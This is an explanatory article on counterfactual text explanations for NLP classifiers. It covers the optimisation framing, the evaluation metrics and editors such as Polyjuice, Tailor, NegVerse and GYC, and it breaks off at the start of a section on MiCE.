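# Counterfactual text explanations in NLP: controllability, stability and the form of the result

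## What a counterfactual text is and what is asked of it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read and write human language. Many of these systems are classifiers, which take a text and return a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A modern classifier has millions of numerical parameters or more, and a person cannot tell from reading them why a particular review received its label. One way to investigate is to use a counterfactual text, an edited version of the input written so that the classifier returns a different label, chosen beforehand. Comparing the two versions shows some of the words on which the label depended.

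A classifier labels the review "The film was boring." negative. Replacing "boring" with "exciting" changes the label to positive. Here the classifier is the explained model and "positive" is the target label. The editor, which makes the replacement, may be a person, a set of rules or another language model. Researchers use such pairs of original and edited texts to explain single predictions, test models for weaknesses and enlarge training sets.

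Film reviews are the simplest case, but the idea also applies to other tasks. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "A child is creating sculptures" contradicts "A child is painting on canvas", but changing the first sentence to "A child is making something" removes the contradiction. In question answering, an editor can change the question so that the same passage gives a different answer.

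### The smallest edit that changes the prediction

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the task as a constrained optimisation problem. Let x be the original text, f the explained model, y = f(x) its prediction, c the edited text and y′ the target label, with y′ different from y. The editor then has to

minimise dist(x, c) over all texts c, subject to f(c) = y′.

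The function dist measures how much the editor has changed the text. The constraint is necessary because the original review, at distance zero, would otherwise be the best answer. We also need to minimise the distance, since otherwise any enthusiastic review of any film would do, and we would learn nothing in particular from comparing it with "The film was boring."

The formulation descends from work on tables of data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people who face automated decisions something they could use without understanding the system's internal logic. Their standard example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 the bank would have agreed. They borrowed the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and turned it into a search, which in the letters above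 reads

min over c, max over λ: λ · (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c).

Here f returns a number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for missing the target y′. The procedure solves for c, then raises λ and solves again until f(c) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues also argued that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one, because the closest may depend on something the person cannot change.

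One of their experiments shows why the method does not transfer directly to language. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data set coded as 0 or 1. The unconstrained search produced race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They therefore fixed the variable at 0, then at 1, and kept the closer of the two solutions. This is easy for one variable with two values, but in a sentence every position could hold any word in the vocabulary, there is no halfway point between "boring" and "exciting", and most combinations of words are not sentences.

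Some early counterfactual explanations were for text. Martens and Provost explained document classifiers by finding words whose removal changed the label, for instance so that a website no longer counted as "adult". Wachter and colleagues considered this the machine-learning work closest to their own, but objected in 2017 that the heuristic did not extend easily to continuous variables, or even to adding words.

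The other source of the idea is research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the social-science literature and concluded that people answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when Q is unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

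Miller distinguishes the foil, which is another outcome, from the counterfactual, which is a situation in which the cause was absent. A counterfactual text contains both. The target label "positive" is the foil, and the replaced word is the altered cause. With two labels, only one foil is possible, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs in this case. The distinction matters with star ratings, because "Why one star rather than two?" and "Why one star rather than five?" may need different edits, and the label that the explained model reaches most easily may not be the one the reader expected. NLP came to this literature rather late, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) still described contrastive explanation as seldom discussed in the field.

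### Validity, proximity, diversity and fluency

The optimisation problem includes only the prediction and the distance. In practice, researchers want counterfactuals to have four properties, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for each. Suppose an editor returns four versions of the review, all written for the target label "positive", and a hypothetical classifier and a careful reader label them as follows.

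| Edited text | Words changed | Model's prediction | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was exciting. | 1 | positive | positive |
| The film was barely boring. | 1 | negative | positive |
| The film kept me awake. | 3 | positive | positive |
| The movie was boring. | 1 | positive | negative |

Validity, or flip rate, is the share of edited texts that receive the target label:

validity = (1/N) · Σ I(f(cᵢ) = yᵢ′),

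where N is the number of edited texts and I equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Three of the four texts receive the prediction "positive", so validity is 3/4, or 0.75.

Proximity is closeness to the original. The usual measure for text is the word-level Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "Exciting" for "boring" is one replacement, and "barely" is one insertion. "Kept me awake" for "was boring" costs two replacements and an insertion. The average is

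(1/N) · Σ dist(xᵢ, cᵢ) = (1 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5 words.

A one-word edit changes a short review more than a long one, so in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) divide the distance by the number of words in the original. For the four-word review, this gives 0.375.

The survey's list of desired properties includes "proximity", but its section on metrics calls the average just computed "Similarity". The formula is a mean distance, so a lower score means a closer text, the opposite of what the name suggests. Other measures of the same property rise as texts come closer, including the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. A reader comparing results between papers first has to check whether a higher or lower score means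 a closer text for each measure.

Diversity concerns several counterfactual texts for one input. It is the mean distance over all pairs among K texts:

diversity = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ dist(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j.

Four texts form six pairs. In table order, starting with the first text against each of the others, the distances are 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 4. Diversity is their average, 16/6, or about 2.67 words. Higher is better here, but many researchers use a similarity score instead of a distance, and then lower is better.

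Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Human raters can judge it, but they are expensive and their judgements are hard to reproduce, so many papers report perplexity instead. A separate language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)), with i running from 1 to n.

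(The survey starts the sum at i = 0, which would give one term too many.) If the language model gave every token a probability of one tenth, perplexity would be 10; lower values mean that the text was more predictable to the model. Perplexity measures only how ordinary the wording is. "The movie was boring." is fluent, but "positive" is an odd label for it, as the table shows.

These properties can conflict. Even when they do not, the optimisation problem may not have a unique solution. In the table, "The film was exciting." and "The movie was boring." both receive the target label and are one word away from the original, so they are equally good by the formula.

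### A changed prediction and a changed true label

They are not equally good to a reader, because only one is a favourable review. An edit can change the explained model's prediction without changing the true label, meaning the label a careful reader would give, or the other way round. In the toy example, replacing "film" with "movie" changes the prediction but not the meaning, perhaps because "movie" was common in the favourable reviews on which the classifier was trained. Inserting "barely" changes the true label but not the prediction. Wang and colleagues give "The film was barely boring." as an example of a positive text, but this classifier still reacts to the word "boring".

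In the original theory, Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual explanation concerns the prediction. They compare it to a statement about someone's beliefs, which need not match reality. For example, if a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn, that trust would vanish if the birthday were different. This describes the person's beliefs and does not show whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

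Counterfactual texts closely resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial perturbation of an image "a counterfactual by a different name", since both are the smallest change that alters the classification. But they noted that the standard methods for images tended to spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas an explanation should change few, and that the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

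Wang and colleagues distinguish counterfactual texts from adversarial examples by whether the true label changes. An adversarial example changes the model's prediction while a human reader sees no relevant difference, whereas a counterfactual text "should ideally" change the judgement of both. Guidotti (2022) describes a related requirement, called discriminative power, in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, a survey that deals mostly with tabular data. It requires that a person would also classify the original and the counterfactual differently because of what changed. He concedes that this is subjective and hard to quantify without experiments on people.

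The optimisation problem does not include the condition introduced by "ideally". Its only constraint is f(c) = y′, which "The movie was boring." satisfies. Excluding such texts from explanations altogether seems a mistake. If swapping "film" for "movie" changes the label, that is probably the most important thing to learn about this classifier, and an editor that returned only meaningful changes would not reveal it. But adding "The movie was boring." to the training set with the label "positive" would teach the model the error that the edit exposed. "The film was barely boring." cannot explain a label change, because the predicted label stayed the same, but it is a good test item.

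The same ambiguity affects reported validity scores. According to Wang and colleagues, some papers have people decide whether an edited text carries the target label, others use a fine-tuned classifier, and others take the majority label from several models. In the toy table, the explained model and the reader each assign the target label to three of the four texts. Validity is 0.75 by either judgment, although the two disagree on half of the texts.

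### Finding words, replacing them, filtering the results

People wrote the counterfactual texts in early data sets by hand. Writing and verifying each text took one group of annotators four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. Programs can also edit texts automatically. Wang and colleagues sorted 66 studies into four groups: writing by people, training a single model on all the objectives together, finding words and then replacing them, and prompting a large language model. Finding and replacing is by far the largest group, and most of its methods follow the same sequence of steps.

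The editor first chooses which words to change. It may pick words that are unusually frequent in texts with a particular label, or use a grammatical parser to find the adjectives and verbs. It may also measure each word's influence on the prediction, for instance by deleting words one at a time. Suppose the classifier gives "The film was boring." a 95% probability of being negative. Deleting "film" lowers the probability to 94%, while deleting "boring" lowers it to 55%, so the editor marks "boring". It also has to decide how many words to mark, because the result drifts away from the original if it marks too many, and the prediction may not change if it marks too few.

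The next step is to choose a replacement. A dictionary of antonyms can supply "exciting" directly. A masked language model, which has learned to fill blanks in text, is more flexible. It might fill the blank after "The film was" with "great", "terrible" or "a". Its ordinary training doesn't favour the target label, so some researchers train it further on texts with that label. Gilo and Markovitch train one such model for each class and keep every suggestion that scores at least half as much as the best one. Their editor can also insert and delete words, and substitute words typical of the target class. In one of their examples, "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" becomes "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining".

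The last step discards failed candidates. "The film was terrible." is still negative, so a check with the explained model removes it. "The film was a." is not a complete sentence, and a fluency check with a language model can remove it. Gilo and Markovitch allow a candidate's language-model loss (the average surprise per token) to be at most 1.5 times that of the input. In the toy example, only "The film was great." passes both checks.

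Each step affects the scores. An editor that only fills blanks in fixed positions is unlikely to produce "The film kept me awake.", and Wang and colleagues name the lack of linguistic variety as the main drawback of masked models. They also warn that filtering distorts comparisons between editors. Methods that use the language model GPT-2 to remove ungrammatical candidates often score higher on fluency than unfiltered ones, which is unsurprising, particularly when the fluency score also comes from GPT-2.

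### Properties of the text and properties of the editor

In their survey, Wang and colleagues define validity, proximity, diversity and fluency, then add a short paragraph on two further properties that recent research includes, controllability and stability. Controllability is roughly how far a user can decide what the editor changes, and stability is roughly whether the result stays the same when there is no reason for it to change. Wang and colleagues cite two works for each property but define neither. They write that these properties serve to control or stabilise generation but "do not directly describe the desired format of the final" counterfactuals, and they leave out a detailed discussion for lack of space.

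The survey cites Guidotti for the remark about format. Guidotti lists the desired properties of counterfactuals separately from those of explainers, the systems that produce them. Counterfactuals should be valid, minimal, similar to the original, plausible, discriminative, actionable, consistent with known causal relations and, as a set, diverse. Explainers should be efficient, stable and fair. He calls an explainer stable if it produces similar sets of counterfactuals for two similar inputs with the same prediction.

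A reader who has the original review, the edited text "The film was exciting." and access to the explained model can check validity, count the changed words and compute the perplexity. Checking diversity takes a few more edited texts. Checking stability or controllability requires running the editor again, with another input or another instruction. For example, one would test whether the editor makes a similar change to "The film was dull.", or whether a user can tell it to leave the adjective alone and insert a negation instead.

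Guidotti classifies stability but includes controllability in neither of his lists. The closest property is actionability, which requires a counterfactual to change only features from a permitted set, and he counts it among the properties of the counterfactual. This is partly reasonable, because if a user allows the editor to change only the last word, anyone who knows the instruction can check from the finished text whether the editor followed it. A single result that follows the instruction is still weak evidence of control, since an editor that always changes the last word would have produced it too.

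## Choosing the kind and place of an edit

A user can try to control four aspects of an edit: where it occurs, what kind of change it is, how large it is, and which label the new text should receive. For "The film was boring.", a user might allow changes only after "was", require a negation, permit one extra word and aim for the label "positive". "The film was not boring." meets all four conditions.

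These choices partly depend on each other. An English negation usually adds a word or two, so the kind of edit limits its size. Fixing the place and kind of edit can also leave little control over the label. Negating "The film was boring." produces a favourable review, while "The film was not long." could be praise or a complaint.

Editors differ in whether they let the user choose the target label, the place of the edit or its kind. A prompt in *iFlip* (2026), a method that revises a text over several rounds, includes the target label but has no field for the place or kind of edit. In one example, "A man making designs in the dirt outside." became "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors.", which reached the target label but kept very little of the original. With Polyjuice, an editor from 2021, the user can choose the place and kind of edit but not the resulting label.

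### Polyjuice: eight codes and a blank

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on several data sets of paired sentences, meaning that they continued its training on these new examples. Each pair consists of an original sentence and an edited version of it. GPT-2 can only continue a text from left to right, so each pair has to become a single line that starts with what the user knows and ends with what the editor should supply. The line contains, in this order:

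1. the original sentence, "The film was boring.";
2. a control code that names the kind of edit, here "negation";
3. the edited sentence with its new words hidden, "The film was [BLANK] boring.";
4. the hidden words, here "not".

During training, GPT-2 learns to predict such lines. Afterwards, the user writes the first three parts, GPT-2 generates the fourth, and a program puts the answer into the blank. The user can also leave out the blanks or the code, in which case GPT-2 generates them. Because the blanked sentence comes before the answer, GPT-2 already has the word "boring" in its input when it fills the gap in front of it. Without the blanked sentence, it would have to generate the middle of a sentence without having the end as input.

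There are eight control codes. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used all eight to enlarge training sets, and it describes most of them in terms of grammar. For example, a lexical edit swaps words without changing their parts of speech. The codes could change the invented sentence "A critic praised the young director" as follows.

| Control code | What changes | Possible result |
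|---|---|---|
| negation | a negation enters the sentence | A critic did not praise the young director. |
| quantifier | an expression of quantity | Three critics praised the young director. |
| shuffle | key phrases change places | The young director praised a critic. |
| lexical | a word, but not its part of speech | A critic mocked the young director. |
| resemantic | a phrase, but not the structure around it | A critic praised the costumes in the first act. |
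| insert | added detail | A critic loudly praised the young director. |
| delete | removed detail | A critic praised the director. |
| restructure | the grammatical structure | The young director was praised by a critic. |

The categories of edit overlap. "No critic praised the young director" is both a negation and a change of quantity, so whether the output matches the code depends partly on how one classifies such cases.

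A user can sample several edits from GPT-2 with one prompt and discard the bad ones. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), for instance, sampled sixteen candidates per sentence, eight with blanks over chosen words and eight without, then filtered and ranked them. Some still contained the words BLANK or EMPTY, left over from the prompt format.

Wu and colleagues used the edits to train and evaluate models on three tasks, and reported about 70% less annotation effort than writing counterfactual texts by hand. The remaining effort is mostly labelling. As *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, Polyjuice does not target a particular label, so people still have to decide how to label each edited text. In the table above, a person would have to notice that "mocked" turns praise into criticism and that "loudly" does not.

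### Tailor: controls for who did what

Polyjuice users can mark where to edit with a blank and choose a broad kind of edit with a code, but neither lets them specify that the new words should give a time instead of a place, or that the person who acted should become the person acted upon. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes its controls from PropBank, a scheme for annotating who did what to whom. In the paper's example, "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete," the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient (the one affected) and the operation room is the location.

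Tailor's input begins with a header that lists the parts to be written. For a verb, the header gives the base form, tense and voice (active or passive). For any other part, it gives a role and, optionally, a keyword. A "complete" keyword fixes the whole phrase, a "partial" one fixes some of its words, and a "sparse" one leaves the wording free. The text to preserve follows the header, with blanks where new text may go. A parser finds the roles in the original sentence and a program masks the parts to be changed, so the user only has to pick operations that alter the header.

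| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| change the tense to present | In the operation room, the doctor comforts the athlete. |
| change the voice to passive | In the operation room, the athlete was comforted by the doctor. |
| swap agent and patient | In the operation room, the athlete comforted the doctor. |
| make the location's keyword partial | Under the dim light in the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete. |
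| delete the location | The doctor comforted the athlete. |

These operations can be combined. In one example, Ross and colleagues changed the location to a time while keeping the word "in", changed the tense, and made the keyword for the patient (the person acted on) less specific. Tailor generated "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking." Polyjuice needs a new control code for each new kind of edit, along with sentence pairs that demonstrate the edit.

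Operations can also take words from elsewhere, such as an accompanying passage. One question in a yes/no data set asks whether the comic-book character Deadpool has a kid, and its passage mentions his bride. Replacing the agent "Deadpool" with "his bride" changes the correct answer from true to false. Two of the authors inspected such edits for 100 questions and accepted 82%, counting an edit as valid if it changed the answer and was fluent or needed only minor fixes. For a harder edit, which changes the word that a phrase such as "at all prices" modifies, they inspected ten candidates per sentence and found at least one valid candidate for 65% of sentences.

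Tailor can be trained without pairs of original and edited sentences. Ross and colleagues took ordinary sentences with role annotations, masked some of the parts, and trained the language model T5 to restore them from the header. But T5 can often predict the missing words without using the header. If a sentence involves an operating room, a doctor, an athlete and the verb "comfort", the most likely version has the doctor comforting the athlete, even if the header assigns the comforting to the athlete. They therefore added examples in which the header contradicts the text, and used unlikelihood training to penalise the model for producing that text. The final training data contained 541,000 of these negative examples and 223,000 ordinary ones.

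### How often the output follows the controls

Polyjuice uses GPT-2 and Tailor uses T5, both from 2019, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do with the same instructions. The scores are still useful as an example of how to measure control.

Ross and colleagues made random changes to the headers of 1,000 sentences, ran a role parser on Tailor's output, and counted how often the parser found what the header specified.

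| Control | Tailor | Without unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| tense of the verb | 80.3% | 70.2% |
| voice of the verb | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| role of a phrase | 70.5% | 60.3% |
| keyword content | 64.5% | 45.1% |

The parser makes mistakes. When one author checked 98 phrases by hand, the correlation between the parser's results and the author's judgments was only about 0.5. In 14 of the 98 cases, the author could not think of any text that would satisfy the random combination of role, keyword and position. Ross and colleagues therefore regard the percentages as a lower bound for edits that a person has designed sensibly. This seems fair for roles, although the parser's errors make the bound approximate. A user who asks for a particular role gets it in about seven cases out of ten, and so still has to check every result.

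Tailor also gives users less control over the place of an edit when they mask several parts of a sentence, because it may reorder or rewrite parts that should have stayed the same. Ross and colleagues scored closeness by comparing the phrases that should have changed with those that did, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. The score was 67.4% when they masked only the phrase to be changed. Masking two more phrases lowered it by 3%, and inserting six extra blanks lowered it by 6%. However, extra blanks made the text slightly more probable according to GPT-2, because Tailor could put a new phrase where it read best.

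Imperfect control can be enough for training data, where an occasional bad edit does less harm. Ross and colleagues swapped agents and patients to create extra examples for natural language inference, about 2% of the original number, and tested the resulting models on HANS. The sentences in each HANS pair share most of their words, but the second often does not follow from the first. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7% on pairs where it does not follow and fell from 99.0% to 81.3% on pairs where it does. Overall accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The models had evidently become less ready to treat shared words as proof, even when the second sentence did follow.

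Tailor also has practical limits. It needs a parser that finds the roles correctly, which is harder for rare roles and for languages with little annotated data. Ross and colleagues evaluated it only on English, and 12 of the 300 outputs in one sample were plainly broken. They suspect the penalty caused this, since a model can avoid forbidden text by producing unnatural text.

### Unrelated content in the blank

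Polyjuice keeps the words outside the blanks, but it can put almost anything inside them. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) introduces NegVerse, an editor that produces only negations, and compares it with Polyjuice. Given "He stayed at the hotel." with "at the hotel" blanked, NegVerse wrote "He stayed away from the hotel.", while Polyjuice filled the blank with "in Germany for three years before moving back with his family to Japan". When the blank covered all of "Everybody loves the coffee in London.", Polyjuice produced a question about the last name of someone's former partner.

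Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki print six such outputs from Polyjuice. Only one contains the word "not", though another has "rather than", which might also count as negation. They selected the examples to illustrate Polyjuice's weaknesses, so the six sentences show how it can fail to follow the negation code but not how often it does.

The comparison also includes scores on five data sets. These are the results for a collection of sentences called STS, with single words blanked.

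| Measure | Better if | NegVerse | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance, divided by the longer sentence's length | lower | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| distance between the grammatical trees | lower | 1.190 | 2.360 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap among the outputs) | lower | 0.594 | 0.422 |
| fluency, scored by a trained model | higher | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| perplexity | lower | 295.9 | 346.2 |

On all five data sets, NegVerse stays closer to the original and Polyjuice is more diverse, whether the blanks cover single words or whole phrases. With single words blanked, fluency hardly differs, and Polyjuice has the lower perplexity on three of the five data sets. The SNLI results are identical to the last digit under both ways of blanking, which looks like a copying error.

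NegVerse discards any candidate whose distance from the original reaches 0.5, so part of its advantage in closeness comes from this filter. Polyjuice's advantage in diversity is also partly an artefact of the metric. Self-BLEU is based on how much outputs differ from each other, so an output unlike the rest, such as the answer about Germany and Japan, improves the score. The abstract nevertheless credits NegVerse with better "negation diversity". This presumably refers to the range of negation types, since NegVerse also produces forms such as "undesirable" and "nobody", but Self-BLEU does not measure that range.

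NegVerse uses rules to improve control over where an edit is made. Polyjuice's automatic blanks often miss the main verb, or an adjective that could take a prefix such as "un-". NegVerse uses a grammatical parse to put blanks on verbs, adjectives, adverbs, determiners, subjects, objects and some prepositions. It still fails at times, particularly with blanks at the end of a sentence, where it produced "A young woman fishing off a dock at no sunset." If the user blanks a whole long sentence, NegVerse sometimes repeats the original. One broken, repetitive output had a perplexity of 3.5, while the correct sentence for the same input had 44.5, so a filter that selected for low perplexity would have kept the wrong one.

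### The cost of sentence pairs

Polyjuice also depends on examples of finished edits. *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a competing editor, argues that Polyjuice cannot be a general method because such examples do not exist for every classification problem. Ross and colleagues cite the expense of paired sentences as a reason for building Tailor.

The objection is strong for new kinds of edit but weaker for new tasks. Negation works in much the same way in a film review and in a question. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* applied the existing codes to both film reviews and pairs of questions that may be duplicates. Adding a kind of edit doesn't always require a large collection of examples, either. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki used 362 examples and left GPT-2 unchanged. They trained only 18,432 numbers that the program places in front of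 each input, about 0.015% of all the parameters. Preparing the examples still took work. The language model Llama 2 wrote 130 of them, and the researchers checked its output by hand, removing pairs that changed too much. In one removed pair, "The new employee quickly connected with his colleagues" had become a sentence about an employee who struggled because of shyness.

### Edits made without the explained model

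Neither Polyjuice nor Tailor uses the model being explained when it generates edits. The classifier in the previous section changed its label when "film" became "movie". Polyjuice's lexical code could produce that edit, but only by chance, because the prompt has no information about the word's effect on this classifier. An editor that measures each word's influence on the prediction could use those measurements to select "film" for replacement.

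The usual remedy is to filter the edits after generating them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes generating many edits, running the explained model on each, and keeping those that change its prediction most. The survey expresses doubt that this is enough for a faithful explanation, because the model serves only as a filter. The doubt seems justified when the aim is to find the closest text with the target label, since a filter can only select from the generated candidates. If "The movie was boring." is not among them, filtering cannot reveal that the classifier depends on "movie".

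When edits don't depend on a particular model, a researcher can generate and label them once, then run them on any number of models and compare the results, including models built later. If the editor had adapted its edits to one model, that model would do worse than the others partly for that reason. Ross and colleagues similarly argue that a low score on a test set means little if every example targets an error the researchers already knew about. Filtering edits by one model's predictions therefore makes sense for explaining that model, but it would bias a comparison between several.

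### Edit types since 2025

Researchers can now describe a kind of edit to a large language model in ordinary language instead of training an editor for it. Several recent projects still define explicit types of edit, usually for one task. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), GPT-4 edited requests to a simulated mobile network, producing 300 pairs of requests. It could change only four named settings and had to leave the rest as they were. One of the four, the number of connected devices, had to stay between 3 and 10. Such restrictions are much easier to verify than "resemantic", because a program can compare the settings before and after the edit.

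*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines five types of edit for questions with implicit assumptions. In one type, GPT-4 writes a question that reverses an assumption, such as one that supposes France had a president instead of a king and asks whether the president would visit Berlin. Another type replaces a key term with a synonym or a broader term, which comes from the dictionary WordNet rather than from a language model.

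People still do some of the editing by hand. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers used predefined rules to negate a logical formula, then manually added the negation to the English sentence to guarantee the quality of the data. One resulting sentence is "All men are immortal." Their choice suggests that they did not want to leave even negation, the most familiar of Polyjuice's codes, to an automatic editor.

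Control over where an edit goes now also extends beyond a blank inside a sentence. *CoCoGEC* (2026) tests grammar correction systems. Its editor makes a minimal revision within the faulty sentence and can also add text before and after it, which changes the context but not the sentence. It uses both kinds of edit to find versions in which the system no longer detects the original errors well.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sets the most detailed restrictions. Its editor changes one named attribute on which a classifier should not rely, such as the gender of the person described. It must leave everything else alone, including awkward phrasing, and it may declare an edit infeasible, an option Tailor lacked for the impossible combinations in its test. A second language model, Claude Sonnet, then judges each rewrite from only the input,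 the rewrite and the target. Automatic checks also require, among other things, that the gendered words agree with the requested edit and that the rewrite has between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the input. A rewrite that also altered a date could pass all the automatic checks, so detecting it would depend on the judge.

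## Steering an edit toward a chosen prediction

An editor can use a classifier's scores while it writes, instead of filtering finished texts. For "The film was boring.", the user names the target label "positive", and the scores steer the editor towards words that make this label more probable. If the classifier is the model being explained, the search can find a dependence like the one on "movie". Two such editors, GYC and MiCE, appeared in 2021. GYC alters the numbers inside a language model until its output changes, while MiCE blanks out words and refills them.

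### GYC: reproduce the text, then change it

*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) presents GYC, a method built on GPT-2 without training the model further. When GPT-2 processes a token, each layer stores two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the current position with the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. The stored pairs serve as GPT-2's memory of the text so far. GYC adds small numbers to them, which changes what GPT-2 generates next without changing its parameters.

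The technique comes from PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a method for steering GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment. PPLM has no input text to preserve, so its output for "positive" can be about anything. GYC therefore first looks for changes to the stored pairs that make GPT-2 reproduce the input, then changes the pairs again to meet a condition, such as a new sentiment or a different place name.

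The proximity term governs the first step:

L_p = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, H̃),

where xₜ is the input's t-th token and H̃ stands for the altered pairs. The sum reaches its maximum, zero, when GPT-2 gives every token of "The film was boring." a probability of 1. Fitting all the words at once failed, because the last word dominated the search and the rest never came out right. The version that worked goes from left to right. It moves on to "film" once GPT-2 generates "The", and goes back if it loses a word it had already recovered.

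The second step needs a score for how well the new text meets the condition. Some classifiers can take GPT-2's scores for all possible words directly, before it has picked any. GYC then uses the differentiable term

L_d = score(o₁ … o_T),

where oₜ holds the scores of every word in the vocabulary at position t. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a slight change in these scores would alter the classifier's result, and hence how to adjust the stored pairs. Words cannot change by degrees, but their probabilities can.

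This works only if the classifier shares GPT-2's vocabulary. Madaan and colleagues trained a simple sentiment classifier for this purpose. It combines the numerical representations of all the words and ignores their order, so "good, not boring" and "boring, not good" would get the same score.

Many other models accept only finished text. For these, GYC uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It draws K texts, gives each a reward rₖ, and maximises

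L_r = Σₖ rₖ · Σₜ log p(yₜᵏ | earlier tokens, Ĥ),

where yₜᵏ is the t-th token of the k-th text and Ĥ the pairs after the second change. Suppose "The film was great." earns a reward of 0.9 and "The film was long." earns 0.3. The first text then counts three times as much, and GPT-2 becomes more likely to produce texts like it. Madaan and colleagues used such rewards with models that recognise names of places or the roles of phrases in a sentence.

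The last term is entropy, which is high when several words are about equally probable and low when one dominates:

L_H = Σₖ Σₜ H(yₜᵏ | earlier tokens).

Without it, GPT-2 might keep returning the input, or produce the same edit K times.

### A term missing from the objective

Madaan and colleagues print the quantity that GYC maximises as

L = λ_r · L_r + λ_H · L_H + λ_p · L_p,

where each λ is a weight. The weights change during the search, which the paper calls annealing. At first λ_p is 1 and the other two are 0, so GYC only tries to reproduce the input. Once it has succeeded, λ_p falls to 0.02, λ_H becomes 0.08 and λ_r also rises above zero. If λ_p stayed at 1, it would keep pulling the text back to the original.

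This formula omits the differentiable term L_d, but GYC evidently used it, since the appendix explains how to implement it and the discussion of results credits it with GYC's ability to change labels. The system diagram pairs entropy with the differentiable score in one place and with the reward in another, so L_d probably replaces L_r, with its own weight, whenever the classifier permits it. But the appendix also lists sentiment labels among the possible rewards, so the sentiment experiments may have used either term or both. Anyone reimplementing GYC from the printed formula alone would leave out the term credited with the label changes.

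### Four stated properties and the results

Madaan and colleagues ask for texts that are plausible, diverse, goal-oriented and effective. A plausible text could occur as a real input, and a diverse set covers much of what the goal allows. A goal-oriented text differs from the original in the aspect the user chose, which makes this a form of controllability. An effective text changes the classifier's label, which they equate with finding a failure. A changed sentiment label is a failure when the edit only moves a friend from London to Chicago, since that shouldn't affect sentiment, but not when it replaces "disappointed" with "pleased".

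They compared GYC with three other ways of generating text. PPLM-BoW, a version of PPLM steered by a list of words, received the first two words of the input and wrote the rest freely. A plain masked language model and CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models, replaced single words. These are the results on Yelp reviews of at most 15 words.

| Measure | Better if | GYC | PPLM-BoW | Masked model | CheckList |
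|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed labels | higher | 70.3% | 35.6% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| similarity among the outputs | lower | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| similarity in meaning to the input | higher | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| distance between grammatical trees | lower | 2.69 | 4.00 | 1.40 | 0.72 |

None of the competing methods used label information, so GYC's lead in the first row mostly confirms that such information helps. The paper's text also claims that GYC has the best diversity on Yelp, although PPLM-BoW's score is slightly better.

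A separate classifier, XLNet, decided whether the label had changed. This guards against edits that work only because of a quirk in the steering classifier, but it also means that the 70.3% doesn't measure GYC's validity for the model that guided it. Any label other than the original counted as a success. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, PPLM-BoW scored higher than GYC (75.3% against 72.1%), which Madaan and colleagues attribute to overlapping classes such as "Village" and "Natural Place". On AgNews, which has four classes of news, both scored about 42%.

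Thirty annotators also rated 600 texts without knowing their origin. They preferred GYC to an adversarial method on all five criteria, including grammar and plausibility, but did not rate the three competing methods in the table.

GYC's best outputs change more than one word and stay on the subject. For example, it rewrote a complaint about lazy waiting staff as "The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance". Other outputs fail as counterfactuals. GYC turned "I have a great experience here" into "I have this dish". When the task was to change the location in "My friend lives in beautiful London.", one of the three printed results kept London and replaced "beautiful" with "gorgeous".

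### MiCE: blanks placed by the explained model

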